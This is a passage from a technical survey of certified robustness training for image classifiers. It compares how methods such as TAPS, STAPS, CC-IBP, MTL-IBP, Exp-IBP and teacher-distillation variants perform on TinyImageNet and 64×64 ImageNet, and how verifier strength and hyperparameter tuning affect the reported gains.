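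When the constant c is 0, only a point exactly on a limit passes back a gradient, and many attack points lie elsewhere. When c is 1, a point close to the lower limit also has a small effect on the upper one. At 0.5, every point affects only the nearest limit. Of the values tested, 0.5 gave the highest share of images for which the back part withstood the attacks. The connector also assumes that each coordinate of ẑ depends only on its own two limits. This is true for a single-step attack, apart from its starting point, but only approximately true for attacks with more steps.

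#### A separate attack for each wrong class

A normal PGD attack looks for the one point with the highest cross-entropy, which can hide a misclassification. Take a problem with three classes and write down, for each point, how far each of the two wrong classes is ahead of the true class. Suppose that the box contains these three points:

- (−0.1, −0.1), with a loss of 1.03
- (0.1, −2), with a loss of 0.81
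- (−2, 0.1), with a loss of 0.81

A single attack finds the point with a loss of 1.03, which the network classifies correctly, even though it misclassifies the other two points. TAPS runs a separate attack for each wrong class and combines the worst gap from each into (0.1, 0.1), which gives a loss of 1.17. On TinyImageNet, TAPS needs 199 attacks per image, but they run only through the back part of the network.

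On MNIST at ε = 0.3, separate attacks gave slightly higher certified accuracy than a single attack when the back part was large. They reached 93.03% compared with 92.91% when the back part had three ReLU layers, and 92.70% compared with 92.41% when it had six. With one ReLU layer in the back part, training with a single attack collapsed, while separate attacks reached 93.62%.

#### Why TAPS still needs the IBP loss

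Mao and colleagues multiply the TAPS loss by the IBP loss. The product is small if either loss is small, so the attacks matter little for an image that is easy to certify with intervals, and vice versa. They also weight the TAPS gradient five times as heavily as the IBP gradient, because the TAPS loss is never larger than the IBP loss.

Without the IBP loss, the networks are too hard to verify. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, training on the TAPS loss alone gave 94.5% accuracy under attack but only 17.5% certified accuracy, measured on the part of the test set that the verifier could process in two days. On TinyImageNet, the relative weight of the two gradients matters less. Certified accuracy was 20.22% with equal weights, 20.82% at the standard weight of five, 20.89% at ten and 20.44% at twenty.

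### STAPS and the TinyImageNet results

SABR and TAPS relax the IBP loss in different places. SABR starts from a smaller box, but its intervals still widen all the way to the output, so a box small enough to avoid over-regularizing the late layers may under-regularize the early ones. TAPS relaxes the loss only in the late layers. STAPS replaces the interval step in TAPS with SABR. It attacks the whole network, places a small box at the attack point, propagates that box through the front part, and runs TAPS's separate attacks on the back part. It also replaces the IBP factor in the loss with a SABR loss.

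The SABR, TAPS and STAPS networks for TinyImageNet use CNN-7 and images cropped to 56×56 pixels. The verifier is MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound program that tightens its bounds with constraints on several neurons at once. For TAPS and STAPS, Mao and colleagues first tried IBP and CROWN-IBP and ran MN-BaB only on images that these left undecided. They kept the MN-BaB settings from the SABR experiments and allowed 1,000 seconds for its search for counterexamples. The table gives the results at 1/255, with an IBP network that they trained and verified for comparison:

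| Training method | Box size λ | ReLU layers in the back part | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 1 | 0 | 25.00 | 19.72 |
| SABR | 0.4 | 0 | 28.85 | 20.46 |
| TAPS | 1 | 1 | 28.34 | 20.82 |
| STAPS | 0.6 | 2 | 28.98 | 22.16 |

The time limit had almost no effect on these figures. Accuracy under attack was 20.94% for TAPS and 22.40% for STAPS, so even a perfect verifier could have certified at most 12 more of the 10,000 images for TAPS and 24 more for STAPS.

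Random variation between training runs is a larger source of uncertainty. Mao and colleagues did not repeat the TinyImageNet runs because they required too much computation. On CIFAR-10, three repetitions of their best method had a standard deviation of 0.23 points at 2/255 and 0.46 at 8/255. By that standard, the 0.36-point difference between SABR and TAPS could be chance, while STAPS's 1.70-point lead over SABR is harder to attribute to chance.

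However, the large lead is specific to TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10, STAPS certified 62.98% against SABR's 62.84% at 2/255, but trailed at 8/255, with 34.65% against 35.13%. A more accurate estimate of the worst-case loss also does not reliably raise certified accuracy, since TAPS on its own was 1.28 points behind SABR at 2/255.

### How much came from the verifier

The comparison tables in both papers compare these results with 17.87% for IBP, which they credit to Shi and colleagues. By that comparison, SABR appears to gain 2.59 points and STAPS 4.29. But the IBP figure came from verification with interval bounds, whereas SABR and STAPS were verified with MN-BaB, a stronger verifier. Part of the apparent gain could therefore come from the verifier.

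The IBP network that Mao and colleagues trained themselves is a fairer baseline. Its accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy were both 19.72%, so every image without a certificate was either misclassified or vulnerable to an attack, and no verifier could have certified more. The gains of SABR (0.74 points), TAPS (1.10) and STAPS (2.44) over this network must therefore come from training, although SABR also trained for 180 epochs instead of 80.

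The remaining 1.85 points, from 17.87% to 19.72%, come from both the better verifier and differences in set-up, such as image cropping. A CIFAR-10 result suggests that the verifier could explain most of this gain at a small radius. On an IBP-trained network at 2/255, MN-BaB certified 2.60 points more than interval bounds did. SABR's advantage may also be larger than 0.74 points. In their work on tightness, Mao and colleagues used MN-BaB for both methods and found SABR ahead by 1.75 points at the usual width (21.21% against 19.46%) and by 1.44 on a network twice as wide.

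It would be misleading to simply add a verifier effect to a training effect, because the new losses only pay off with a strong verifier. This is clearest in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mao and colleagues, who checked the same networks in both ways:

| CIFAR-10 radius and training method | Certified with IBP (%) | Certified with MN-BaB (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255, IBP | 53.54 | 56.14 |
| 2/255, TAPS with five ReLU layers in the back part | 24.36 | 61.56 |
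| 8/255, IBP | 34.26 | 34.60 |
| 8/255, TAPS with one ReLU layer in the back part | 32.92 | 35.10 |

At 2/255, the better verifier alone adds 2.60 points to the IBP network's result. Changing only the training loss lowers the result by 29.18 points, but making both changes raises it by 8.02. A researcher in 2018 who tried TAPS and checked the network with interval bounds would have concluded that TAPS had failed.

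Müller and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied λ in SABR. At λ = 1, all verifiers gave similar results. As λ decreased, the accuracy certified by interval bounds fell quickly, while the accuracy certified by MN-BaB rose at first and fell only when the networks became too hard for it to verify.

They also ran MN-BaB on networks from earlier papers. For a CROWN-IBP network at 2/255, certified accuracy rose from the published 53.97% to 58.19%, although the network did not quite match the published description. Its accuracy under attack was 59.58%, so no verifier could have certified the 62.57% that the SABR network reached in the same comparison. At 8/255, the IBP network of Shi and colleagues reached 35.30% certified accuracy with MN-BaB, against 35.25% for SABR, whose clean accuracy was three points higher.

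### Training cost and 64×64 ImageNet

SABR took 57 hours and 24 minutes to train on TinyImageNet with one RTX 2080 Ti. TAPS took 85 hours and STAPS took 239 hours, both on one Titan RTX. Shi and colleagues' fast IBP training took about ten hours on different hardware for 80 epochs, the same number as STAPS.

Using one ReLU layer instead of two in the back part cut STAPS training time by more than half, to 97 hours, and lowered certified accuracy by only 0.12 points, to 22.04%. For TAPS, adding a second layer raised training time from 85 to 262 hours, increased certified accuracy by 0.02 points, and reduced clean accuracy by 1.32 points.

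Verification was fast by comparison. MN-BaB took about two hours for the SABR network, and the full verification took six and a half hours for TAPS and almost ten for STAPS. One reason is that the verifier can skip the roughly 70% of images that these networks misclassify without any perturbation.

Both papers used only MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, not 64×64 ImageNet. Training time is a plausible reason, since 64×64 ImageNet has almost 13 times as many training images as TinyImageNet. With the same number of epochs and the same speed per image, SABR would take about a month on one card and STAPS more than four months. STAPS would take even longer in practice, because it would need 999 separate attacks per image instead of 199.

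## Blending attack and bound losses: CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP

STAPS certifies 22.16% of the TinyImageNet images, but it needs an elaborate combination of attacks and interval bounds. De Palma et al. (ICLR 2024) hypothesized that the details of such combinations matter little, and that a good training loss mainly needs one adjustable parameter that moves it from the adversarial loss to the IBP loss. They tested this with about the simplest losses that have such a parameter, which run an attack, compute interval bounds separately, and average the two results. The best of these networks certified 26.39% of the TinyImageNet images at ε = 1/255 and 13.30% of the 64×64 ImageNet images.

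### Three ways to average

De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if a single parameter α controls where the loss falls between two standard losses. The loss rises steadily from the cross-entropy at the point an attack found, when α = 0, to the IBP loss, when α = 1. SABR's loss is also expressive, with the relative box size λ serving as α. TAPS is harder to adjust because the split between its intervals and its attacks can only move by whole layers.

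For each wrong class, let m_att be the true class's lead over it at the attack point, and let m_IBP be the lower bound that IBP gives for this lead over the whole permitted region. Let L_att and L_IBP be the cross-entropies computed from these two sets of margins. The three new losses are:

- CC-IBP (for "convex combination") averages the margins and then takes the cross-entropy of (1 − α) · m_att + α · m_IBP.
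- MTL-IBP (for "multi-task learning") averages the losses: (1 − α) · L_att + α · L_IBP.
- Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses, which is the same as multiplying powers of them: L_att^(1 − α) · L_IBP^α.

Exp-IBP is closely related to the TAPS objective, which multiplies the TAPS loss by the IBP loss. When α = 1/2, Exp-IBP is the square root of a similar product.

All three losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss when α is small and the attack misses the worst point, so they are unsound in the same sense as SABR's loss.

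### The three losses on one image

In a two-class problem, each image has only one margin m, the true class's lead over the other class, and the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−m)). If the attack finds a point where the true class still leads by 1, but IBP only guarantees a lead of at least −5, then L_att = 0.313 and L_IBP = 5.007.

For α = 0.1, CC-IBP mixes the margins to 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−5) = 0.4, which gives a loss of 0.513. MTL-IBP gives 0.9 · 0.313 + 0.1 · 5.007 = 0.783. Exp-IBP gives 0.313^0.9 · 5.007^0.1 = 0.413. Other values of α give:

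| α | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| 0.01 | 0.330 | 0.360 | 0.322 |
| 0.1 | 0.513 | 0.783 | 0.413 |
| 0.5 | 2.127 | 2.660 | 1.252 |
| 1 | 5.007 | 5.007 | 5.007 |

For any number of classes and the same α, the MTL-IBP loss is at least as large as the CC-IBP loss, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the margins, and at least as large as the Exp-IBP loss, because an arithmetic mean is never smaller than a geometric mean. With two classes, the CC-IBP loss always lies between the other two, but with more classes it can also fall below the Exp-IBP loss.

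The choice of formula has a larger effect on the gradients, which determine how strongly training acts on each margin. MTL-IBP applies a separate cross-entropy to each margin. The gradient's magnitude is small for an image that looks correctly classified (0.27 at a margin of 1) and near its maximum for one that looks badly wrong (0.99 at −5). At α = 0.1, the weighted gradient is therefore 0.1 · 0.99 on the IBP margin and 0.9 · 0.27 on the attack margin, so the first is 41% as large as the second. CC-IBP has only one cross-entropy, so its gradients are in the ratio of the weights, 0.1 to 0.9, and the gradient on the IBP margin is 11% as large as the one on the attack margin.

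Exp-IBP divides the gradient of each loss by that loss. This multiplies MTL-IBP's ratio by L_att/L_IBP, which is 0.063 here, so the gradient on the IBP margin is only 2.6% as large as the gradient on the attack margin. The same α can therefore give very different amounts of interval training in the three methods, especially when the interval bounds are loose.

### Network, attack and verifier

The network is CNN-7, as in the work on SABR, TAPS and STAPS, and training again includes the penalties that Shi and colleagues introduced for the warm-up. The attack is PGD from a single starting point. In some settings De Palma and colleagues ran it over a larger region than the one they later verified. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, by Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), compares this to SABR's practice of multiplying the interval bounds by a constant below 1 before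 each ReLU. Both shift the balance of training towards the attack.

Each of the three losses needs one attack and one interval computation per training image. Unlike in TAPS and STAPS, the number of attacks doesn't depend on the number of classes, which makes these losses much easier to use on 64×64 ImageNet.

After training, the branch-and-bound verifier OVAL had up to 1,800 seconds per image. Later experiments suggest that such a long limit adds little. Kaulen and colleagues compared time limits on networks they had trained themselves, using a different verifier, α,β-CROWN. For each limit, they looked at the Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network beats on both clean and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds did not change the fronts and reduced the total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours. On TinyImageNet,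 keeping the same fronts required a limit of 250 seconds.

### Results at 1/255

De Palma and colleagues report the following accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | TinyImageNet, clean | TinyImageNet, certified | 64×64 ImageNet, clean | 64×64 ImageNet, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 38.61 | 26.39 | 19.62 | 11.87 |
| MTL-IBP | 37.56 | 26.09 | 20.15 | 12.13 |
| Exp-IBP | 38.71 | 26.18 | 22.73 | 13.30 |

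On TinyImageNet, all three beat STAPS by about four points in certified accuracy and by more than eight in clean accuracy. The longer verification time can't explain the lead in certified accuracy, because the STAPS network withstood attacks on only 22.40% of the images. Even with a perfect verifier, it would have been 3.69 points behind MTL-IBP, which has the lowest certified accuracy of the three.

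The three methods' certified accuracies on TinyImageNet are too close to rank. They span 0.30 points, or 30 images out of 10,000, and repeated runs of earlier methods on CIFAR-10 had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.5 points. The approximate level of certified accuracy seems reliable, at least for CC-IBP. De Palma's six later CC-IBP runs averaged 26.45%, 0.06 points above the original figure. Clean accuracy in those runs was 2.70 points higher, so his training settings had probably changed.

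On 64×64 ImageNet, all three methods reach roughly twice the 6.13% certified accuracy that Gowal and colleagues reported in 2018. Exp-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, 1.17 points above MTL-IBP and 1.43 above CC-IBP, and its clean accuracy is at least 2.58 points higher than theirs. On 50,000 evaluation images, a gap of 1.17 points is 585 images, far more than the choice of test images would produce by chance.

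### What cheaper verifiers can prove

These results used small values of α. For CC-IBP, α was 0.01 on TinyImageNet and 0.05 on 64×64 ImageNet, compared with 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Such small values put little weight on the interval bounds, so training does little to keep the intervals narrow, and IBP alone certifies less than 1% of the images on either dataset.

However, most of the certified images don't need branch and bound. It raised certified accuracy over the better of CROWN and IBP by 2.81 points on TinyImageNet and 1.23 points on 64×64 ImageNet, about one in ten of the certified images on each dataset. Even without it, CC-IBP had higher certified accuracy on TinyImageNet than STAPS had with a complete verifier.

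On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, branch and bound matters more. It accounted for 18% of CC-IBP's certified images, and it similarly raised MTL-IBP's certified accuracy from 51.35% with the faster bounds to 63.24%. Kaulen and colleagues retrained this MTL-IBP network with the published settings. CROWN certified 50.09% of the test images and 68.76% withstood attacks, which left almost 19% undecided without a stronger verifier. At 8/255, where the published MTL-IBP network had much more interval training, switching to branch and bound raised certified accuracy only from 34.64% to 35.44%.

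Branch and bound gains little over CROWN on the two larger datasets, so a researcher comparing many values of α can rank the networks quickly with CROWN and use branch and bound only on the best few. Kaulen and colleagues tuned their networks this way.

### Why the 64×64 ImageNet comparison favours Exp-IBP

De Palma and colleagues caution against taking Exp-IBP's lead on 64×64 ImageNet as evidence that the formula matters, because they ran branch and bound on this dataset only for networks with α of at least 0.05. This restriction favours Exp-IBP.

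The gradients of the example image show how this can happen. At α = 0.05, Exp-IBP's gradient on the IBP margin is only 1.2% as large as its gradient on the attack margin. To match this ratio, CC-IBP would need α = 0.012 and MTL-IBP would need α = 0.003, both far below the minimum of 0.05. The restriction therefore allowed Exp-IBP to train mostly on attacks, while the other two methods had to put more weight on the interval bounds. The exact values depend on the image, but at the same α, Exp-IBP puts less weight on the bounds than the other two whenever the IBP loss is much larger than the attack loss.

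The published results fit this explanation. More weight on interval bounds usually lowers clean accuracy, and CC-IBP and MTL-IBP have lower clean accuracy than Exp-IBP on 64×64 ImageNet. CC-IBP's chosen value there is 0.05, the smallest allowed, so its best value may well be smaller. On TinyImageNet, where the search included smaller values, the chosen value was 0.01 and CC-IBP matched Exp-IBP.

Lowering α further would eventually reduce certified accuracy. At α = 0 the loss is that of adversarial training, and when De Palma later trained a 64×64 ImageNet network that way, his verifier certified none of the first 500 images. Certified accuracy must therefore fall sharply somewhere between α = 0.05 and α = 0. Without results from that range, it is unclear how much of Exp-IBP's 1.17-point lead would remain if all three methods used their best α.

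### Tuning α matters more than the formula

Certified accuracy on TinyImageNet depends heavily on α. At the two ends of its range, pure IBP training reached 19.82% in *CTBENCH*, and De Palma's adversarial training reached 17.4% on the first 500 images. CC-IBP, which mixes the two, reached 26.39%. These networks come from different experiments, but CC-IBP's lead of more than six points over either end is far larger than the 0.30-point difference between the three formulas. The best α for CC-IBP was also fifty times as large on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as on TinyImageNet, so a method with a fixed balance could not do well on both.

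Kaulen and colleagues later compared the three losses on CIFAR-10, using the same automated search to tune α and the other training settings for each. At 2/255, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP performed about equally well, with MTL-IBP slightly ahead at high certified accuracy and CC-IBP at high clean accuracy. Exp-IBP was slightly worse than both. At 8/255 all three were close, with MTL-IBP ahead. Exp-IBP's lead on 64×64 ImageNet therefore does not carry over to CIFAR-10, so its formula is less likely to have a general advantage. Kaulen and colleagues did not run this comparison on TinyImageNet or 64×64 ImageNet.

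For TinyImageNet, the best evidence that the settings matter more than the formula comes from retuning MTL-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues did this and reached 39.80% clean and 30.45% certified accuracy. The certified accuracy is 4.36 points higher than that of the original MTL-IBP network, a gain about fifteen times the original spread between the three formulas. The two most important changes were a smaller α and a larger perturbation radius in training than in verification, so the whole gain can't be attributed to α alone. A retuned SABR performed comparably, which also suggests that the exact way of mixing attacks and bounds is secondary.

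The best α also depends on how much weight clean and certified accuracy are given, since α trades the first for the second. De Palma and colleagues chose their settings by the sum of the two, which weights them equally, so the networks in their table may not have the highest certified accuracy these losses can produce. The sums on TinyImageNet are 65.00 for CC-IBP, 64.89 for Exp-IBP and 63.65 for MTL-IBP. Choosing α by certified accuracy alone might lead to different settings and a different ranking.

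### A closer estimate of the worst case can give a worse network

De Palma and colleagues examined how α affects both the loss and the trained network for several expressive losses. They found that choosing α so that the training loss more closely matched the true worst-case loss did not necessarily give a better combination of clean and certified accuracy. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 results at 2/255, where TAPS trailed SABR despite its closer estimate.

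The same α is used for every image, which is part of the difficulty. Suppose the attack in the two-class example narrowly missed the worst point, and the true smallest lead is 0.8 instead of 1. The true worst-case loss is then 0.371. CC-IBP matches it at α = 0.033, MTL-IBP at 0.012 and Exp-IBP at 0.061. For another image, the attack may have found the worst point exactly, and then every α above zero gives too high a loss, so an α that makes the average error zero could still give the wrong loss for almost every image.

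Certified training also needs a network that the verifier can handle, and even a perfect estimate of the worst-case loss does not account for this. In the earlier toy network with scores ReLU(wx + 1) and ReLU(wx + 0.9), the true worst-case loss is 0.644 at w = 1 and at every smaller positive w, so training on it would never bring w below 0.5, where the IBP proof succeeds.

At w = 1, MTL-IBP with α = 0.01 gives a loss of 0.645 instead of the correct 0.644. The error comes entirely from loose interval bounds, which tighten as w decreases. Training therefore lowers w until the interval proof succeeds, though slowly at first because the gradient is only about 0.001. CROWN could have certified this network at w = 1, but on CNN-7 even branch and bound leaves some images undecided. Overestimating the worst case in the loss pushes the network towards weights for which proofs are easier to find.

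The drawback of this extra pressure is that narrow intervals restrict what a network can compute. The best α therefore depends on the strength of the verifier as well as the accuracy of the loss. A stronger verifier can handle looser intervals, so α can be smaller, which leaves the network freer to fit the images. For now, the dependable way to find a good α is to train networks with several values and verify them.

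## Adding an adversarially trained teacher

Even with a well-chosen α, a network loses much of its accuracy on unaltered images when it is trained for certification. The CC-IBP networks that De Palma trained on 64×64 ImageNet classify 26.41% of these images correctly, while the same architecture reaches 40.30% with adversarial training. Two papers from 2026 use knowledge distillation, with the aim of recovering some of this accuracy. In this method, one network (the student) is trained to imitate another (the teacher), which here is adversarially trained. The student has the same architecture as the teacher but also trains on interval bounds.

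De Palma's method, CC-Dist, makes the student match the teacher's internal features. Four months later, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduced AD-CERT, which makes the student match the teacher's class probabilities. On TinyImageNet at ε = 1/255, CC-Dist networks averaged 27.61% certified accuracy and a single AD-CERT network reached 28.19%, with larger gains in clean accuracy.

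### Why a teacher might help

Training on interval bounds weakens or switches off some neurons that help to tell classes apart. An image's label does little to prevent this, because it specifies only which class should have the highest score. A teacher provides a more detailed target, including values for individual features. If interval training pushes a useful feature towards zero and away from the teacher's value, the distillation loss rises, and lowering that loss counteracts the push. The student still needs training on interval bounds, because a perfect copy of the teacher would be just as hard to certify as the teacher itself.

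This explanation is hard to separate from a more general effect of distillation. De Palma cites earlier work in which distilling a network into a second one with the same architecture and training goal improved performance, in both ordinary and adversarial training. Part of the gain may therefore be unrelated to interval bounds.

### CC-Dist: matching the teacher's features

The features are the outputs of the last hidden layer, from which the final linear layer computes the class scores. CNN-7 normally has 512 of them, but De Palma used 1,024 on 64×64 ImageNet so that there would be more features than classes. For each training image, CC-Dist does the following:

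1. Run the teacher on the unaltered image. Call its features t.
2. Run a PGD attack on the student. Call the student's features at the attack point h.
3. Use IBP to compute a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each student feature over the whole permitted region.
4. Pull these limits towards the attack point: l′ = (1 − α)h + αl and u′ = (1 − α)h + αu.
5. For each feature, take the larger of (l′ − t)² and (u′ − t)². The sum over all w features is the distillation loss R.

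Apart from regularization, the full loss is

L = L_CC-IBP + (5/w) · R,

so the second term is five times the average squared error per feature.

Suppose the teacher's value for a feature is 2, the student's value at the attack point is 1.6, and the IBP bounds are 0 and 5. With α = 0, only the attack point counts, and the squared error is 0.16. With α = 1, the whole interval counts, and the error is 9. De Palma used α = 0.005 for CC-Dist on both larger datasets. In this example, that gives an interval from 1.592 to 1.617 and an error of 0.166, so the student is matched to the teacher almost only at the attack point. De Palma expects a simpler version that leaves the IBP bounds out of R to work on these datasets too, but he tested it only on CIFAR-10.

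Both terms of the loss use the same α. Because the final layer is linear, interval arithmetic on l′ and u′ gives exactly the blended margins that CC-IBP uses, so the classification and distillation losses act on the same intervals.

### What the teacher adds to CC-IBP

De Palma trained six networks with each method on each dataset, using the same code and verifier. The table gives the averages at ε = 1/255, in per cent, along with the accuracy of one teacher per dataset:

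| Dataset | Network | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | CC-IBP | 41.31 | 30.00 | 26.45 |
| TinyImageNet | CC-Dist | 43.86 | 32.30 | 27.61 |
| TinyImageNet | Teacher | 47.18 | 34.17 | 17.4 (first 500 images) |
| 64×64 ImageNet | CC-IBP | 26.41 | 16.75 | 13.56 |
| 64×64 ImageNet | CC-Dist | 28.62 | 18.35 | 14.12 |
| 64×64 ImageNet | Teacher | 40.30 | 25.34 | 0.0 (first 500 images) |

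On TinyImageNet, the teacher adds 2.55 points of clean accuracy and 1.16 points of certified accuracy. The gains on 64×64 ImageNet are 2.21 and 0.56 points. The 95% confidence intervals of CC-IBP and CC-Dist do not overlap on any of the three measures, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance differences between training runs. The student closes 43% of the gap in clean accuracy between CC-IBP and the teacher on TinyImageNet, but only 16% on 64×64 ImageNet.

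The teachers' certified accuracies are measured on the first 500 images, which are not typical, so they are not directly comparable with the averages above them. One CC-Dist network for 64×64 ImageNet has 5.6% certified accuracy on those images and 13.96% on all 50,000. On TinyImageNet, the first 500 images are easier than average, and the verifier certifies nearly twice as many of them for the student as for its teacher.

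Accuracy under attack rose about twice as much as certified accuracy on TinyImageNet. The gap between them grew from 3.55 to 4.69 points, so a stronger verifier might reveal a larger certified gain. Verification is already slower for the distilled networks. De Palma estimates 77 hours for CC-Dist on TinyImageNet, compared with 45 for CC-IBP, and 14 days instead of 9 on 64×64 ImageNet. Training, including the teacher's, takes almost 70% longer on TinyImageNet and 40% longer on 64×64 ImageNet.

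### Separating the teacher from the tuning

Much of the improvement over the original CC-IBP results came before De Palma added a teacher. On 64×64 ImageNet, he lowered α from 0.05 to 0.005, well below the minimum in the earlier experiments. CC-IBP's clean accuracy rose from 19.62% to 26.41% and its certified accuracy from 11.87% to 13.56%, slightly above Exp-IBP's 13.30%. The wider last hidden layer may also have contributed to these gains, but they support the suspicion that Exp-IBP had led because of the earlier minimum for α rather than a better formula. The teacher accounts for only a quarter of the total rise in certified accuracy from 11.87% to 14.12%.

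On TinyImageNet, CC-Dist used α = 0.005 and its baseline, CC-IBP, used α = 0.003. With 0.003 for both, CC-Dist reached 44.08% clean and 27.40% certified accuracy, compared with 41.28% and 26.53% for the first CC-IBP run. The teacher therefore added 2.80 points of clean accuracy and 0.87 points of certified accuracy. De Palma also tried several teachers and chose among them by their students' results. CC-IBP had no equivalent choice, so CC-Dist may have benefited more from tuning on the evaluation images.

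The gain also appears with other training losses, which makes it more credible. De Palma added a teacher to SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R (which combines adversarial training with a penalty on unstable ReLUs). Over four TinyImageNet runs per method, clean accuracy rose by 2.65 to 3.09 points and certified accuracy by 0.85 to 1.07 points. The confidence intervals for certified accuracy were clearly separate only for MTL-IBP.

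On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a teacher with ordinary training and an adversarially trained teacher both raised the student's clean accuracy by about two points, but only the adversarially trained one raised certified accuracy. Without a teacher, clean accuracy was 79.51% and certified accuracy was 63.50%. The figures were 81.48% and 62.52% with the ordinary teacher, and 81.55% and 64.60% with the adversarially trained one.

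A stronger robust teacher did not help on TinyImageNet either. De Palma tried PreActResNet18, a residual network with 50.90% clean accuracy. Its student reached 43.03% clean and 26.09% certified accuracy, below the 44.08% and 27.40% reached with the weaker CNN-7 teacher. PreActResNet18 had trained for only 30 epochs, against 100 for CNN-7, so this does not rule out a benefit from larger teachers.

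### AD-CERT: matching the teacher's probabilities

AD-CERT keeps the teacher away from the interval bounds. Let p be the teacher's class probabilities on the unaltered image and q the student's class probabilities at the point that an attack on the student found. The loss is

L = (1 − α) · KL(p, q) + α · L_IBP, with KL(p, q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p, q) is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. L_IBP is the usual IBP loss for the true label. The formula is the same as MTL-IBP's, except that the imitation term replaces the cross-entropy at the attack point. For TinyImageNet, the full training objective weighted this loss by 0.9 and added an ordinary loss on unaltered images.

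Minimizing the cross-entropy attack term always pushes the true class's score further above the others, whereas the KL attack term, KL(p, q), reaches its minimum at a finite lead. If the teacher assigns 75% to the true class and 25% to the only other class, that minimum is at a lead of ln 3, or about 1.10.

This can reduce the conflict with the interval bounds. In the earlier two-class example, the true class leads by 1 at the attack point, but IBP guarantees only a lead of −5. Doubling the weights and constants of the final layer changes these values to 2 and −10. This raises the IBP loss from 5.0 to 10.0 but lowers the cross-entropy at the attack point from 0.313 to 0.127. With the 75% teacher, the doubling instead raises KL(p, q) from 0.001 to 0.065, so both parts of the AD-CERT loss increase. A very confident teacher would remove most of this advantage because its target lead would be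 much larger.

On TinyImageNet, the AD-CERT network reached 40.06% clean accuracy, 31.14% accuracy under AutoAttack and 28.19% certified accuracy. Its teacher reached 46.78% clean accuracy and 33.16% under AutoAttack. The verifier certified none of the teacher's first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. This is weak evidence about the rest, because even if a network's certified accuracy were 17.4%, ten randomly chosen images would all fail certification about 15% of the time.

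These TinyImageNet figures come from one training run, and there are no figures for 64×64 ImageNet. The closest baseline is an MTL-IBP network from the same code library, CTBench, with 35.97% clean and 27.73% certified accuracy. AD-CERT is 4.09 points higher in clean accuracy but only 0.46 points higher in certified accuracy.

AD-CERT's small lead in certified accuracy disappeared when its robust loss had a weight of 0.7, the value used for MTL-IBP. With that weight, it reached 41.38% clean and 27.68% certified accuracy. AD-CERT also used a smaller α and a larger attack region than the MTL-IBP network. It is unclear how much of the gain in clean accuracy comes from the teacher, because there is no TinyImageNet run that removes the teacher and keeps these settings.

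Repeated runs are available only for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Over three runs, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% certified accuracy and MTL-IBP 35.05%, with nearly equal clean accuracy.

### Features or probabilities

The best AD-CERT and CC-Dist results do not show which kind of imitation works better. They come from different verifiers, OVAL with 600 seconds per image for CC-Dist and α,β-CROWN with up to 1,000 for AD-CERT. The AD-CERT network for TinyImageNet is also a cheaper variant of CNN-7, with a doubled stride in its last convolution. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* includes a closer comparison on TinyImageNet, with the same library, teacher, settings and verifier for both methods:

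| Method | Clean (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 41.38 | 30.68 | 27.68 |
| CC-Dist | 43.79 | 32.66 | 23.57 |

CC-Dist has higher clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, but its certified accuracy is 4.11 points lower. Its first two results are close to De Palma's own averages, while its certified accuracy is about four points below his.

The shared settings are a likely reason, because they were tuned for AD-CERT. With these settings, the attack extended to twice the permitted radius, whereas De Palma's TinyImageNet attack stayed within it. He also chose his teacher specifically for CC-Dist. The paper acknowledges that more tuning could narrow the gap. The experiment is therefore better evidence that CC-Dist is sensitive to its settings than that probabilities make better targets.

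In De Palma's test on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, matching the teacher's features gave 64.60% certified accuracy, compared with 63.65% for matching its output scores. But the output-score version applied the KL divergence to margins that included interval bounds, which AD-CERT is designed to avoid.

### The highest results by late 2026

The highest certified accuracy on TinyImageNet by late 2026 appears to be 30.45%, from an MTL-IBP network that Kaulen and colleagues retuned and trained without a teacher. The highest with a teacher is AD-CERT's 28.19%. On 64×64 ImageNet, the highest at ε = 1/255 appears to be CC-Dist's six-run average of 14.12%.

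De Palma's MTL-IBP baseline averaged 26.37% on TinyImageNet, about four points below what the same loss can achieve with more thorough tuning. Adding a teacher improved that baseline by 0.89 points, but neither distillation paper tests whether a teacher would also improve the better-tuned network.

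## What happens when the methods are retuned and rerun

Papers on certified training usually compare a new method, tuned by people who know it well, with figures that earlier papers obtained using their own settings and verifiers. Three groups have retrained older methods on TinyImageNet under more equal conditions. SABR's certified accuracy rose from a published 20.46% to 28.86% in the most thorough of these experiments, and IBP came within half a point of the published result for STAPS. But the best methods that combine attacks with bounds still led those without attacks by more than six points.

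### Choosing settings on the evaluation images

De Palma and colleagues tuned their settings on the evaluation images and cite four earlier papers that did the same. Kaulen and colleagues call this practice clearly problematic but follow it in their main experiments to keep their results comparable with earlier ones.

The bias comes from reporting the highest of several results. Suppose a group tries 20 equally good settings, and the measured accuracies scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. On average, the highest will be 0.56 points above the true value. Part of this excess is specific to the evaluation images and would disappear on new ones. The rest comes from a lucky training run and would disappear if the network were retrained with the same settings. The excess grows with the number of settings tried, so a new method with a long search benefits more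 than a baseline with a short one.

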